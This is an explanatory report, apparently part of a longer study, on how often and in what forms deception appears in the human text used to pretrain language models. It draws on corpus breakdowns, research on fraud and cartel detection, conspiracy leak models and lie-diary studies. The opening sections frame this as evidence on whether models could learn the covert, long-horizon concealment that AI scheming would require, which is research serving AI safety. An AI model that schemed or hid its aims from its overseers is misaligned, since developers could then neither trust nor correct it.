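# What kinds of deception human text depicts and records

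## What language models read and what counts as deception in it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of human writing, mostly web pages, along with books, scientific papers and computer code. Some of this writing is deceptive or describes people who lie, bluff or keep secrets. The amount and kinds of such writing matter to researchers who worry about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers do not want while appearing to comply. A model would have to deceive in order to scheme, and human writing is the first place it could have learned how.

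### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of unstructured text (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). That text is called the pretraining corpus.

The principle predates neural networks, and *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) traces it to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on coding messages and to a method based on counting. To estimate how probable the sentence "Call me Ishmael" is, one counts how often "me" comes after "Call" and "Ishmael" after "me" in a collection of writing, then converts the counts into probabilities. For decades the standard model used only the two preceding words. A neural network learns rules instead of storing counts, and these rules also cover sequences absent from the collection. Current models can take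 millions of preceding words into account.

For a text made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, training lowers this quantity:

L = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so L is small when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens the writer wrote. L does not measure whether the text is true, and when a swindler's letter contains a false sentence, the correct prediction is that false sentence.

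A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives as a plausible author of that text might, and it has no settled habit of answering questions. Imitation here means learning to produce what the people in the training text would have written or done next. Post-training, which is all later training, includes training on example answers, which gives the model the manner of an assistant, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores for the results of what it tries. Pretraining draws only on the corpus, while reinforcement learning can also reward behaviour that no person ever wrote down.

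In practice there are stages between pretraining and post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on another 100 billion, then a stage with longer documents. More than half of the midtraining text consists of mathematics problems, code, quiz questions and worked reasoning that other models generated. Human writing therefore makes up most of the text in the first stage and a smaller share after it.

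Dearnaley's *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (2023), a post on an online forum for AI safety, sets out the view that models learn deceit from human examples. It argues that a training set of a trillion tokens or more contains many millions of instances of lying, and that a base model will often respond with deceit to a prompt that people on the internet or in fiction tend to follow with deceit. Dearnaley also holds that copying is the only likely route to deceit during pretraining, because feedback at every token pushes the model towards existing text. A model with a secret purpose would need extra machinery that didn't improve its predictions, and training would gradually remove it. Reinforcement learning gives sparser feedback and could reward a deceitful strategy, which would then probably reuse what the model had already learned by imitation.

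This argument rests on reasoning, with little measurement behind it. In the post's one demonstration, ChatGPT was asked to lie about the location of the Eiffel Tower and replied that it stands in Antarctica among the penguins. The reply shows that a model can say something false when told to, but it is weak evidence of any skill at deceiving, since nobody would believe it. Dearnaley points out that real deceit, especially over a long period, also requires plausible lies, some understanding of what the other person is thinking, and a false story that stays consistent and separate from what the liar believes. If models learn those abilities from examples, their skill at deceiving depends a good deal on which examples the corpus contains.

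### Deception, horizon and two kinds of text

Deception means deliberately causing or maintaining a false belief in someone by lying, misleading or concealing. This excludes honest mistakes, which account for a great many of the false statements on the web. Novelists do not deceive their readers, who know they are reading fiction, although the characters may deceive one another. The definition includes concealment because a person can maintain someone's false belief without saying anything false, for instance by leaving a payment out of a list.

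The horizon of a deception is the time, or number of steps, it must last to succeed. A bluff at cards must last until the hand ends. An employee who steals from a firm and keeps working there must get past every audit for years. A deception's horizon has no fixed relation to the length of the text about it. An encyclopedia entry may cover a thirty-year double life in four sentences, while a novelist may spend a chapter on a lie that lasts a minute.

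Text length also matters because the models in *Olmo 3* processed pretraining text in windows of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 English words, and a full-length novel is far longer. When a lie is exposed two hundred pages after it is told, the lie and its exposure will rarely have fallen within one window, so the models had little opportunity to learn the connection. A later stage with longer documents partly corrects this, but it used at most 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total.

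A corpus can contain deception in two forms. The first is an account of deception, a true or fictional text that tells the reader someone deceives, such as a court opinion that explains how a bookkeeper disguised thefts as payments to suppliers. The second is unmarked deceptive text, which is itself meant to deceive and which nothing in the corpus labels as false. An example is a glowing hotel review that the hotel's owner posted under an invented name.

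The court opinion shows a model the bookkeeper's method and motive, the mistake that exposed the thefts, and the reasoning of the people who noticed. The fake review shows it only how to write a similar review. The model is trained on that review exactly as it is on an honest guest's, and it may have no way to tell them apart.

### The claim in four parts

The claim at issue concerns the balance of all this material. It holds that the deception in human text is mostly:

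1. interpersonal, in that one person deceives another, or a few others, in the course of ordinary dealings;
2. short, with a horizon of minutes, hours or days;
3. fictional;
4. exposed afterwards, so that the deceived party or the public finds out.

The fourth part implies that long, successful concealments should be nearly missing from the corpus, however common they are in life, because they leave no record. If the claim and this implication both hold, a model that learns by imitation has many examples of face-to-face lying but very few of the patient concealment that scheming would require.

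Which kind of deception is most common in text depends on whether we count deceptions or tokens. A single famous fraud may fill thousands of articles, several books and a film script, while a white lie to a neighbour takes up half a line in a blog. White lies would easily outnumber frauds, but frauds might take up more tokens. Since a model learns token by token, the volume of text is probably the more relevant measure, though a model is unlikely to learn as much from a thousand retellings of one fraud as from a thousand different frauds.

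The fourth part also depends on who learns of the deceit. Any account of a deceit reveals it to the reader, so the fourth part is a claim about the world only if it refers to the people deceived. In fiction, the audience often knows from the first act what the victim may never learn. Unmarked deceptive text is an exception to the fourth part by definition, because nothing in the corpus exposes it, and the more of it there is, the weaker the claim.

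### The make-up of an open web corpus

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) published a detailed breakdown of web text by genre in *Organize the Web*. They started with 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most open corpora draw on, and removed junk and duplicates to leave 200 billion. They then sorted every page by topic and by format, with 24 categories for each. A large model, Llama-3.1-405B, labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller classifier trained on those labels then labelled the whole corpus.

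The table gives the percentage of the corpus in each of the categories most relevant to deception. The last two columns give the shares that remain after each of two quality filters.

| Category | Unfiltered corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By format** | | | |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
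| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonfiction writing (essays, profiles, memoirs) | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Knowledge articles (encyclopedic) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Audio transcripts | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **By topic** | | | |
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Literature | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
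| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Crime and law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The table cannot settle the third part of the claim, because it does not show how much deception each genre contains per token. The genres' shares of text do seem to count against it. Creative writing, which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, makes up 1.9% of the unfiltered corpus, and personal blogs alone make up twelve times as much. Fiction would therefore need about twelve times as much deception per token as blogs to match them. That ratio is high but not absurd, because plots depend on secrets and lies, and most blog posts contain neither.

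Several of the labels are easy to misread. "Literature" covers literary criticism, linguistics, philosophy and related subjects. Fiction goes under whatever topic it deals with, so an excerpt from a novel about a first date counts as social life. Reading the 4.9% for literature as the share of fiction would overstate that share by a factor of two and a half. "Crime and law" is narrower than it sounds, because Wettig and colleagues place financial crime and litigation under finance and business. A newspaper's account of an accounting fraud would therefore normally fall outside the 3.1%, and a summary of a film about a con artist would probably count as entertainment. Every page has both a topic and a format, so the 3.1% and the 1.9% overlap and together cover less than 5%.

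The smallest shares are the least certain. When the large model was at least 75% confident of its label, the small classifier agreed with it on 91.8% of format labels overall, but on only 80.5% in the worst category. If the classifier had mistaken one blog in a hundred for a story, those errors would make up about an eighth of the pages labelled creative writing. Each page also gets only one format label, so a blogger's long story about a cheating flatmate is labelled a blog post whether or not it happened.

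A small percentage of a very large corpus is still a large amount of text. Creative writing, at 1.9% of 200 billion tokens, comes to 3.8 billion tokens, or nearly 30,000 novels of 100,000 words each.

### How filters change the mix

Developers usually filter a corpus like this before training on it, scoring pages for quality and keeping the best. How they define quality affects which kinds of deception remain. FineWeb-Edu is a small model trained on a larger model's ratings to score a page's educational value. DCLM-fasttext scores pages by their similarity to a set of reference texts, most of which are conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues applied each filter to the same 200 billion tokens and kept the highest-scoring 30 billion or so.

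The two filters produce very different mixes of text. FineWeb-Edu cuts creative writing from 1.9% to 1.3%, while DCLM-fasttext raises it to 5.4%. Comment sections fall by almost half under FineWeb-Edu and rise by half under DCLM-fasttext. FineWeb-Edu also removes nearly all user reviews, a likely place to find deceptive text that isn't marked as such, and quadruples the share of encyclopedic articles.

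A model trained on the FineWeb-Edu selection would thus meet deception more often in summaries written after the event, and less often in stories, arguments and gossip. Whether the third and fourth parts of the claim hold for a given model depends partly on its training data, which its developers chose for reasons unrelated to deception, usually to improve its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

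Cruder filters act earlier, and some directly affect unmarked deceptive text. *Olmo 3* describes starting the web portion of its corpus with 252.6 billion documents, blocking known spam and adult sites, deleting pages with common spam phrases, and discarding text that was too short, too long or too repetitive. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion. Scam messages tend to circulate in many near-identical copies, so removing duplicates should thin them out even where the spam filters miss them.

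The same developers applied another rule to academic and other PDF files. If a file contained personal information, they kept it only if documents of that type were meant for the public, so they kept conference papers and removed bank statements. The rule protects privacy, and it removed only 4.9% of the files then remaining. But if a payment that somebody is still hiding were recorded anywhere, it would be in documents like bank statements, which the rule removes.

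The final mix then gives extra weight to science, mathematics and software, and repeats the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. *Olmo 3* sorts its pages by topic, not format, so its figures do not show how much of the mix is creative writing. Its quality classifier was trained on reference texts much like those used for DCLM-fasttext, which would tend to raise the share, while the extra weight on technical topics would tend to lower it. The corpus is public, so anyone with enough computing power could measure the share by running the format classifier over it.

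### Books and court opinions

Fiction once made up a far larger share of training data. Roland and So recount that OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand novels heavy in romance and fantasy, and that Google trained BERT on the same novels plus Wikipedia. Nearly all the deception in the first GPT's pretraining data was therefore fictional.

Later corpora were much bigger and more mixed. Roland and So cite Alex Reisner's 2023 analysis in *The Atlantic* of approximately 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model. About a third of the titles in this collection, known as Books3, were fiction, by authors such as Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith. That fraction doesn't measure how much of LLaMA's whole corpus was fiction.

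Recent open corpora give books a smaller role, or none of their own. *Olmo 3* lists the sources of its pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, as follows:

| Source | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 76.1 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6 |
| Code | 6.9 |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.6 |
| arXiv papers | 0.9 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04 |

The Olmo 3 mix has no separate source for general books or court opinions, so any it contains came from the web crawl or the PDFs. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of a different type of language model, still trains on it with the same mixture weights. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares several open mixes and finds that the Olmo 3 mix has the smallest share of general web text, and even that is about 77%. The make-up of the web therefore largely decides the make-up of the open corpora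 of the past two years.

A corpus without a book collection can still contain as much fiction as one with books. A third of Books3 would be some 57,000 titles, or about 7 billion tokens at 100,000 words each. If creative writing made up 1.9% of the web pages in Dolma 3 Mix, it would come to about 86 billion tokens, more than ten times as much. But a corpus without books has shorter texts. A web page typically holds a story, a chapter or a lyric, which is too short to depict a deception that takes a whole novel to unfold.

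Kandpal and colleagues assembled the Common Pile from 30 sources of public-domain and openly licensed text. It includes 40 million pages of US court decisions and judges' opinions from the Caselaw Access Project, and another 900,000 cases from 479 courts from the Court Listener database. Its historical books were mostly published before 1929 and are out of US copyright, so most of its novels are about a century old. It also includes British parliamentary debates, US federal regulations and millions of patents. Judges' accounts of long-running frauds would make up a far larger share of the training text for a model trained on this corpus than for one trained on Dolma 3 Mix, and there would be hardly any modern thrillers.

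A source's weight in training can differ from its share of the collected text. When Kandpal and colleagues trained models, they raised or lowered each source's weight according to how well small test models performed on it, and repeated the smaller sources about six times in a run of one trillion tokens.

### Why nobody has counted the deception itself

No one appears to have published a direct count of deceptive content in a pretraining corpus. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of strategic lying by language models, gives the closest figure. It reports that internal emails from Enron, the fraudulent energy company, make up about 0.16% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. That figure includes all the emails in the archive, whether or not they are deceptive.

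Counting accounts of deception looks feasible. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset from the company Essential AI, attaches twelve labels, including subject, page type and depth of reasoning, to each of 23.6 billion web documents. The labelling took about 90,000 hours of processor time. None of the labels concerns deception. The closest, technical correctness, grades whether a page is right, regardless of what its writer believed. The same method could add a label for pages that describe someone deceiving, though it would be subject to the same sort of errors as the genre labels.

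Unmarked deceptive text is hard to identify with the method, because the evidence lies outside the text. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) shows that a sound label requires knowing what the writer believed. The researchers asked participants how far they agreed with a statement, had them argue for it, and labelled an argument deceptive when its writer did not believe the statement. Several billion web pages can't be labelled this way, because nobody can ask all the people who wrote them what they believed.

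Estimates of how much text is deceptive also depend on whether they count documents or words. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) reports on 2,084 truthful and deceptive statements about events in people's lives. In the deceptive statements, lies made up about a third of the words on average, and the rest was true. On that evidence, the share of text classed as deceptive would be about three times as high when measured by document as when measured by word. Training on such deceptive documents would teach a model to place a few false sentences among many accurate ones.

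Even a perfect count would cover only corpora that outsiders can inspect, and the leading laboratories do not publish their training data mixes. *Essential-Web v1.0* notes that developers rarely disclose the composition of the training data even for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that transparency is declining as datasets grow. Genre shares in open corpora are therefore a proxy for those in closed ones, and the amount of text in a genre is itself only a proxy for the amount of deception in it.

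## Which deceptions get written down

Nobody has counted the deceptions in a training corpus, but a simple model can show which real ones are likely to appear there. A novelist can write about any deception that comes to mind, but a true account of a concealment usually exists only because somebody discovered it. Some deceivers later reveal their own secrets, but the model excludes these cases.

### Two ways for a concealment to end

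Suppose a bookkeeper is hiding thefts from an employer. Each year there is some chance that somebody finds out, called the discovery rate, d. There is also some chance that the concealment ends without anyone finding out, because the bookkeeper stops, dies or no longer has anything to hide. This is the quiet-ending rate, q. If both rates stay the same from year to year, then:

probability that somebody discovers the concealment = d / (d + q)

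average duration in years = 1 / (d + q)

With both rates at 0.1, half of all concealments come to light and the average one lasts five years. (Strictly, d and q are continuous rates, which are close to the chance per year when they are small.)

A concealment that comes to light can produce news reports, court papers and books. One that ends without being exposed tends to leave very little in writing, partly because the people involved hide or destroy the evidence. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* (Connor, 2011) describes how members of cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high, destroy written agreements, keep incriminating spreadsheets at home and use code names on the telephone. Their false statements to customers and journalists may survive on the web, but with nothing to mark them as deceptive.

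### Why length alone causes no bias

The concealments we know about may be typical in length. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us…?*, showed that if all cartels have the same rate of collapse and the same rate of discovery, the discovered ones last exactly as long on average as cartels in general. Discovered cartels are therefore not necessarily shorter or longer than the rest, though economists had argued for both views. Some held that they are shorter because the authorities cut them off, and others that they are longer because a cartel that falls apart within months may never attract attention.

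The reason is that the rate of discovery, d, and the rate of quiet endings, q, stay in the same proportion at every age. Discovery ends a fraction d/(d + q) of the concealments that end in their first year, and the same fraction of those that end in their twentieth. The density of discoveries at age t is d·e^(−(d+q)t). Dividing by the total fraction discovered, d/(d + q), gives (d + q)·e^(−(d+q)t), which is the density of durations for all concealments. So although discovery shortens concealments, the durations of the discovered ones are a fair sample of the whole.

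The length of a concealment therefore does not by itself make it less likely to reach the corpus. Bias appears only when concealers differ from one another, and its direction depends on how they differ.

### Clumsy and skilled concealers

Suppose a hypothetical population has equal numbers of clumsy concealers, with d = 0.3, and skilled ones, with d = 0.03. Both groups have q = 0.1, so they differ only in how easily other people find them out.

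| | Clumsy | Skilled | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery | 75% | 23% | 49% |
| Average duration | 2.5 years | 7.7 years | 5.1 years |
| Share of all cases | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of discovered cases | 76% | 24% | 100% |

The discovered cases last 3.7 years on average, compared with 5.1 years for all cases. Someone who took the discovered cases as typical would believe that three in four concealers are clumsy and would underestimate the average length of a concealment by 27%.

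Differences in q have the opposite effect. Suppose every concealer has d = 0.1, but half have q = 0.3 and half have q = 0.03. The average over all cases is again 5.1 years, but the discovered cases now average 6.4 years, because short-lived cases tend to end before anyone notices them.

In the first example, the skilled concealers who reach the record are as good at concealment as the ones who got away, because both had the same discovery rate and differed only in luck. Their cases average 7.7 years, and a full account of one would show a reader how a competent concealment works, including the accident that ended it. Fewer cases reach the record as d falls further. At d = 0.001, somebody discovers only 1% of concealments. At d = 0 nobody discovers any, so no number of exposed cases can show whether such concealments exist.

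### How much people write about each case

The amount of text about a kind of concealment is the number of cases, times the chance of discovery, times the number of words people write about each discovered case. The last factor can reverse the bias in the table. If people write ten times as many words about each discovered skilled case as about each discovered clumsy one, skilled cases fill about 75% of the text, although they make up half of all cases and 24% of discovered ones. The average duration, weighted by words, rises to 6.4 years, longer than the true average.

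The factor of ten is an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. But any factor above 3.25 would give skilled cases more than their true share of the text. That does not seem hard to reach, since a fraud that ran for eight years will usually have more victims, documents and lawsuits than one that ran for two. Deceptions that ran for a long time before being exposed can therefore be over-represented in a corpus, while undiscovered ones still contribute no text.

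Money strongly affects which discovered cases generate text. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, studied shareholder lawsuits that accuse US companies of misleading investors. In their main comparison period, about 2% of large firms faced such a suit over a newly revealed fraud, against 0.5% of firms with less than $750 million in assets. They attribute the gap to lawyers, who nearly always sue when a fraud is revealed at a large company with plenty of money to pay them, but may not sue a small one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, lacks the budget to pursue every case. It issued about 54 accounting enforcement releases a year from 2001 to 2014, while shareholders filed about 220 class actions a year.

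The documents may also contain less information about the deception than their number suggests. All the alleged frauds in the shareholder suits that Dyck and colleagues used ended in settlements, because the insurance that covers executives does not pay if a court convicts them. No court therefore ruled on whether anyone meant to deceive. The dates recorded for cartels are also unreliable. Harrington and Wei note that a cartel's official starting date is either the earliest for which evidence exists or one negotiated between the companies and the authority, so the true start is probably earlier. Accounts of exposed cartels will therefore tend to understate how long the cartels stayed secret.

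### Concealments still running

A corpus also lacks every concealment that was still under way and undetected when its developers collected the text. In the example, skilled concealments last about three times as long as clumsy ones, so if equal numbers of each begin every year, about three quarters of those under way at any moment are skilled.

The record of the last few years leans further towards clumsy deceivers than the record of the 1980s does, because skilled concealments take longer to discover. Of the concealments that began five years before the collection date, people will have discovered 65% of the clumsy ones but only 11% of the skilled ones. Given unlimited time, they would discover 75% and 23%. A corpus collected later would therefore partly correct the imbalance.

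Harrington and Wei had the same problem because their data ended in 2004. A cartel that formed in 2002 could appear in the data only if it lasted three years or less. Their main estimates use cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985, because in 1993 the US revised its leniency programme for companies that confess, which could have changed both rates. When they tried cartels that formed from 1985 to 2004, the data barely changed their starting assumptions, which they attributed to the absence of long-lived cartels.

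### Estimating undetected corporate fraud

To learn how much deception stays hidden, researchers need cases in which people suddenly looked much harder for it than usual. Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists also looked harder, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

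The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so none of the companies could have behaved better in expectation of the extra scrutiny. The estimate rests on a simple ratio:

share of frauds normally detected = rate of revealed fraud at other companies / rate of revealed fraud at former Andersen clients

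If fraud comes to light a third as often at other companies as at the closely watched ones, and both groups commit fraud equally often, then normal scrutiny catches about a third of it. Dyck and colleagues calculated this ratio for four kinds of misconduct. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, 0.34 for companies that had to correct their published accounts, 0.47 for fraud alleged in shareholder suits and 0.52 for enforcement actions by the regulator. Their best estimate, 0.33, combines the first two, because new auditors were well placed to find those. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.45.

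In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If one such fraud in three is ever found out, dividing by 0.33 puts the share of large companies committing such fraud in any year at about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. In the model, the same one-in-three assumption makes q about twice d.

The first of the method's two assumptions is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before the scandal. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of fraud and suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. They also compared frauds revealed between 2004 and 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and again found no significant difference. That result also counts against the idea that the new auditors only sped up the discovery of frauds that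 would have come out anyway, since Andersen's former clients would then have had fewer frauds left to reveal.

The second assumption is that the extra scrutiny uncovered every fraud at the former Andersen clients. It surely missed some, which would mean that normal detection is below a third and fraud is more common than 10%. The study therefore gives a lower bound on hidden fraud.

Its main weakness is that it rests on only 21 auditor-detected frauds and 168 corrected accounts, which is why the interval is wide. Still, other methods give similar or larger figures. In one statistical model, 10% to 15% of newly listed companies were engaged in fraud, and in a survey of 169 finance chiefs, respondents estimated that 18% of companies manipulate their earnings to misrepresent performance. Large listed companies face auditors, analysts and regulators, so it would be surprising if people who hide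 things from a spouse or a small employer were found out more reliably, although no comparable experiment exists for them.

### What discovered cartels can and cannot show

Harrington and Wei applied their theory to 224 price-fixing cartels that the US Department of Justice had successfully prosecuted, which had lasted 5.8 years on average. After allowing for differences in how easily cartels collapse and how easily the authorities find them, they concluded that this figure could overstate the average for all cartels by as much as 10% or understate it by as much as 15%. The true average would then lie between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. Harrington told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that the small size of the bias was the biggest surprise of the work.

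This suggests that real cartels differ less from one another than the clumsy and skilled concealers in the example, where the bias was 27%. But the result depends on the researchers' assumptions about undiscovered cartels. They assumed an average chance of discovery between 2.5% and 20% a year, and they excluded distributions that would let cartels last almost indefinitely. These assumptions largely rule out a group of cartels with a discovery rate near zero, which would hardly appear in the data even if it existed.

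The data are even less informative about how many cartels stay hidden. Harrington and Wei put the sum of the discovery rate, d, and the rate at which cartels end undiscovered, q, at about 17% a year. Durations can be used to estimate that sum, but not d and q separately. If d is 0.15 and q is 0.02, the authorities eventually find 88% of cartels. If the values are swapped, they find 12%. Either way, the average duration is 5.9 years and the discovered cartels would look the same.

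Several economists and lawyers have overlooked this. An influential study of US cases from 1961 to 1988 gave an annual figure of 13% to 17%. This is the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, so it sets only an upper limit on the chance of discovery. Later writers took it to be the chance that the authorities catch a cartel in a given year, and one law review article cited it as the share of US cartels ever detected. Harrington and Wei admit that one of them had also made the first mistake.

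Most of the published estimates that Connor collected put the share of cartels discovered since the Second World War at between 10% and 33%. Connor describes many of them as beliefs based on old data, and at least some figures in circulation depend on the mistaken reading of durations. The range is also too wide for practical use. *Probability of cartel detection* (2026), a study of Peru, explains that a fine deters a cartel only if it is at least the illegal profit divided by the chance of detection. The minimum fine would therefore be about three times the profit at a 33% chance of detection and ten times at 10%.

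Ormosi tried to get around the problem in *A tip of the iceberg?* by using biologists' software for estimating animal populations to study 588 companies that the European Commission had caught in cartels between 1985 and 2009. Biologists catch animals, release them and count how many turn up in a later catch. If few do, the population must be large. With companies, the method still requires assumptions about those that are never caught. Davies and Ormosi separately estimated that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones. The evidence supports the view that a large share of cartels stays hidden, though it cannot establish how large.

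### Leak rates taken from exposed conspiracies

A popular argument holds that big secrets always get out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put it on a mathematical footing, in order to test theories such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. Suppose that each of N conspirators has a small chance p per year of causing a leak, and that any leak exposes the plot. The probability that the secret is out after t years is then:

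L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ corresponds to the discovery rate d, and the model has no quiet endings. Grimes estimated p from three scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and misleading forensic evidence at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each was exposed. His lowest estimate was about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, a moon-landing hoax involving the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years.

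All three scandals are in the sample because somebody exposed them. The example with clumsy and skilled concealers shows how this kind of selection inflates the estimated discovery rate. The discovered cases last 3.7 years on average, which Grimes's rule converts into a rate of 0.69/3.7, or about 0.19 a year. That is six times the true rate for the skilled group. The rule predicts that 84% of concealments come to light within ten years, but in the example only 45% do, and only 17% in the skilled group.

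Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases might make p too high, but argued that other choices more than made up for it. He had chosen high figures for the number of conspirators, such as all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency, which lowers the estimated chance per person, and had used the lowest of the three results. These choices do lower the estimate, but nobody knows whether they lower it enough, because the size of the bias depends on the secrets that never came out.

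Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) makes this objection, which goes back to the philosopher David Coady, and adds several others. The most damaging concerns the number of conspirators. Most of NASA's staff would not have needed to know about a hoax, and Hagen suggests that perhaps a few hundred people would have been able to reveal one. With 400 conspirators and the same p, Grimes's formula gives only an 8% chance of exposure in fifty years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Grimes, because p would be higher if he had counted only the people who knew about the three real scandals, but it shows that his conclusion depends heavily on a number that nobody can check.

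Hagen also objects that Grimes dated the Tuskegee deception from 1947, when doctors began to withhold penicillin, although they had been misleading the men since 1932. Counting all forty years would cut the lowest estimate of p by more than a third, but it would raise the predicted life of a moon-landing hoax only from 3.7 to about 4.6 years.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. For a conspiracy whose members gradually die off, its equation allowed the probability that the secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes published a *Correction* about five weeks later and used the corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The correction doesn't change the results for conspiracies with a constant number of members, and it doesn't address the choice of cases.

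Grimes also assumes that any leak is enough to expose a secret, which is not true of one of Grimes's own examples, the National Security Agency's surveillance. Hagen points out that other insiders had described the surveillance before Edward Snowden did, and that few people took much notice until Snowden produced documents. A corpus may therefore contain a true report of a concealment years before most readers believe it, alongside false accusations that look much the same.

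Coady also argues, and Hagen repeats, that a conspiracy may still have succeeded even if it is later exposed, because many conspiracies need secrecy only for a limited time. The same applies to the bookkeeper who needs to hide a theft for two years, until the firm destroys its old records. At the rates used above, 77% of the skilled concealments that eventually come to light last more than two years first, as do 45% of the clumsy ones. Even a corpus of only exposed deceptions would therefore include many that lasted as long as the deceiver needed.

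## Lies in conversations, games and personal writing

Most of the lies people tell are small and soon over, though frauds and cartels can run for years. Psychologists have studied small lies by asking people to keep diaries, and archives of online games show which players were lying. Both kinds of evidence are relevant to the first two parts of the claim, that deception in human text is mostly interpersonal and short.

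### What lie diaries record

For *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 college students and 70 other adults to spend a week recording their social interactions and every lie they told. A lie meant any deliberate attempt to mislead someone, with or without words, except answering "fine" to a routine "How are you?" The students told about two lies a day and the other adults about one. Both groups said they had planned these lies very little, did not regard them as serious and did not worry much about getting caught. Serota et al. (2010), in *Prevalence of Lying in America*, report that published estimates range from 0.59 to 1.96 lies a day.

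People differ widely around these averages. Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan later followed more than 630 people for 91 days and recorded about 116,000 lies, or roughly two per person per day. UAB News (2021), the news service of Levine's university, reports that three quarters of the participants told zero to two lies a day, while about 6% averaged more than six and the top 1% more than 15. On those figures, the most prolific 6% told at least around a fifth of all the lies. Lying made up 7% of the participants' communication, and almost 90% of the lies were little white lies.

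*A Qualitative Study of Truthful, Deceptive, and Mixed Interactions* (Cacuci, Masip and Visu-Petra, 2026) notes that participants in the 1996 diary study lied mostly about their feelings, actions, plans and whereabouts, and more often about themselves than about anyone else. It also describes a recent study in which college students lied to parents and teachers about schoolwork and how they spent their time, while their lies to friends were more often told out of kindness or to keep a boundary. Diary studies have found that people tell fewer lies per conversation to those they feel close to.

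In one study, 30 Romanians, 27 of them women, kept diaries for up to two weeks. They described 223 lies, 191 of them told in conversations where they also said something true. This fits the earlier finding that most of the words in a deceptive written statement are true.

Diaries are better for counting lies than for measuring how long a deception lasts. Someone who has hidden a debt from a spouse for years may go a week without having to lie about it, and a diary of that week would miss the deception. Cacuci and colleagues mention research on couples who lied partly to keep up earlier lies. Such a lie looks trivial in a diary, although it is part of a much longer deception.

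### Which of these lies people write about

The diaries do not show how many of these lies anyone later wrote about, so any answer is an inference. People probably never write about most white lies. A woman who praises her friend's haircut despite disliking it has no reason to write a blog post about it, and the friend does not know she lied. Someone who discovers a partner's affair may write thousands of words to strangers on an advice forum. White lies should therefore make up far less than 90% of the text about everyday lying, and the deceptions people do write about should last longer than those in the diaries.

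People who were deceived can write about it only after they find out, so their accounts always describe deceptions that were discovered. A deceiver can write while the deception is still working. For example, someone might post anonymously to ask whether to tell their husband about a secret loan, which he has not discovered and may never discover. The post may also include the reasons for the secret, the cover stories and the times he nearly found out.

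Posts like this are an exception to the fourth part of the claim, that deceptions in text are mostly exposed afterwards. There could be many of them, because personal blogs and comment sections together made up 31% of the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted by format. But nobody seems to have counted how many posts come from each side, and readers cannot tell whether an anonymous confession is true.

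People also lie in writing. Serota et al. cite a comparison in which the rate of lying was highest on the telephone and lowest in e-mail. Written text might therefore contain fewer lies than talk, although an e-mail to a colleague is a poor guide to how people behave in public under an invented name.

### Lies in the game of Diplomacy

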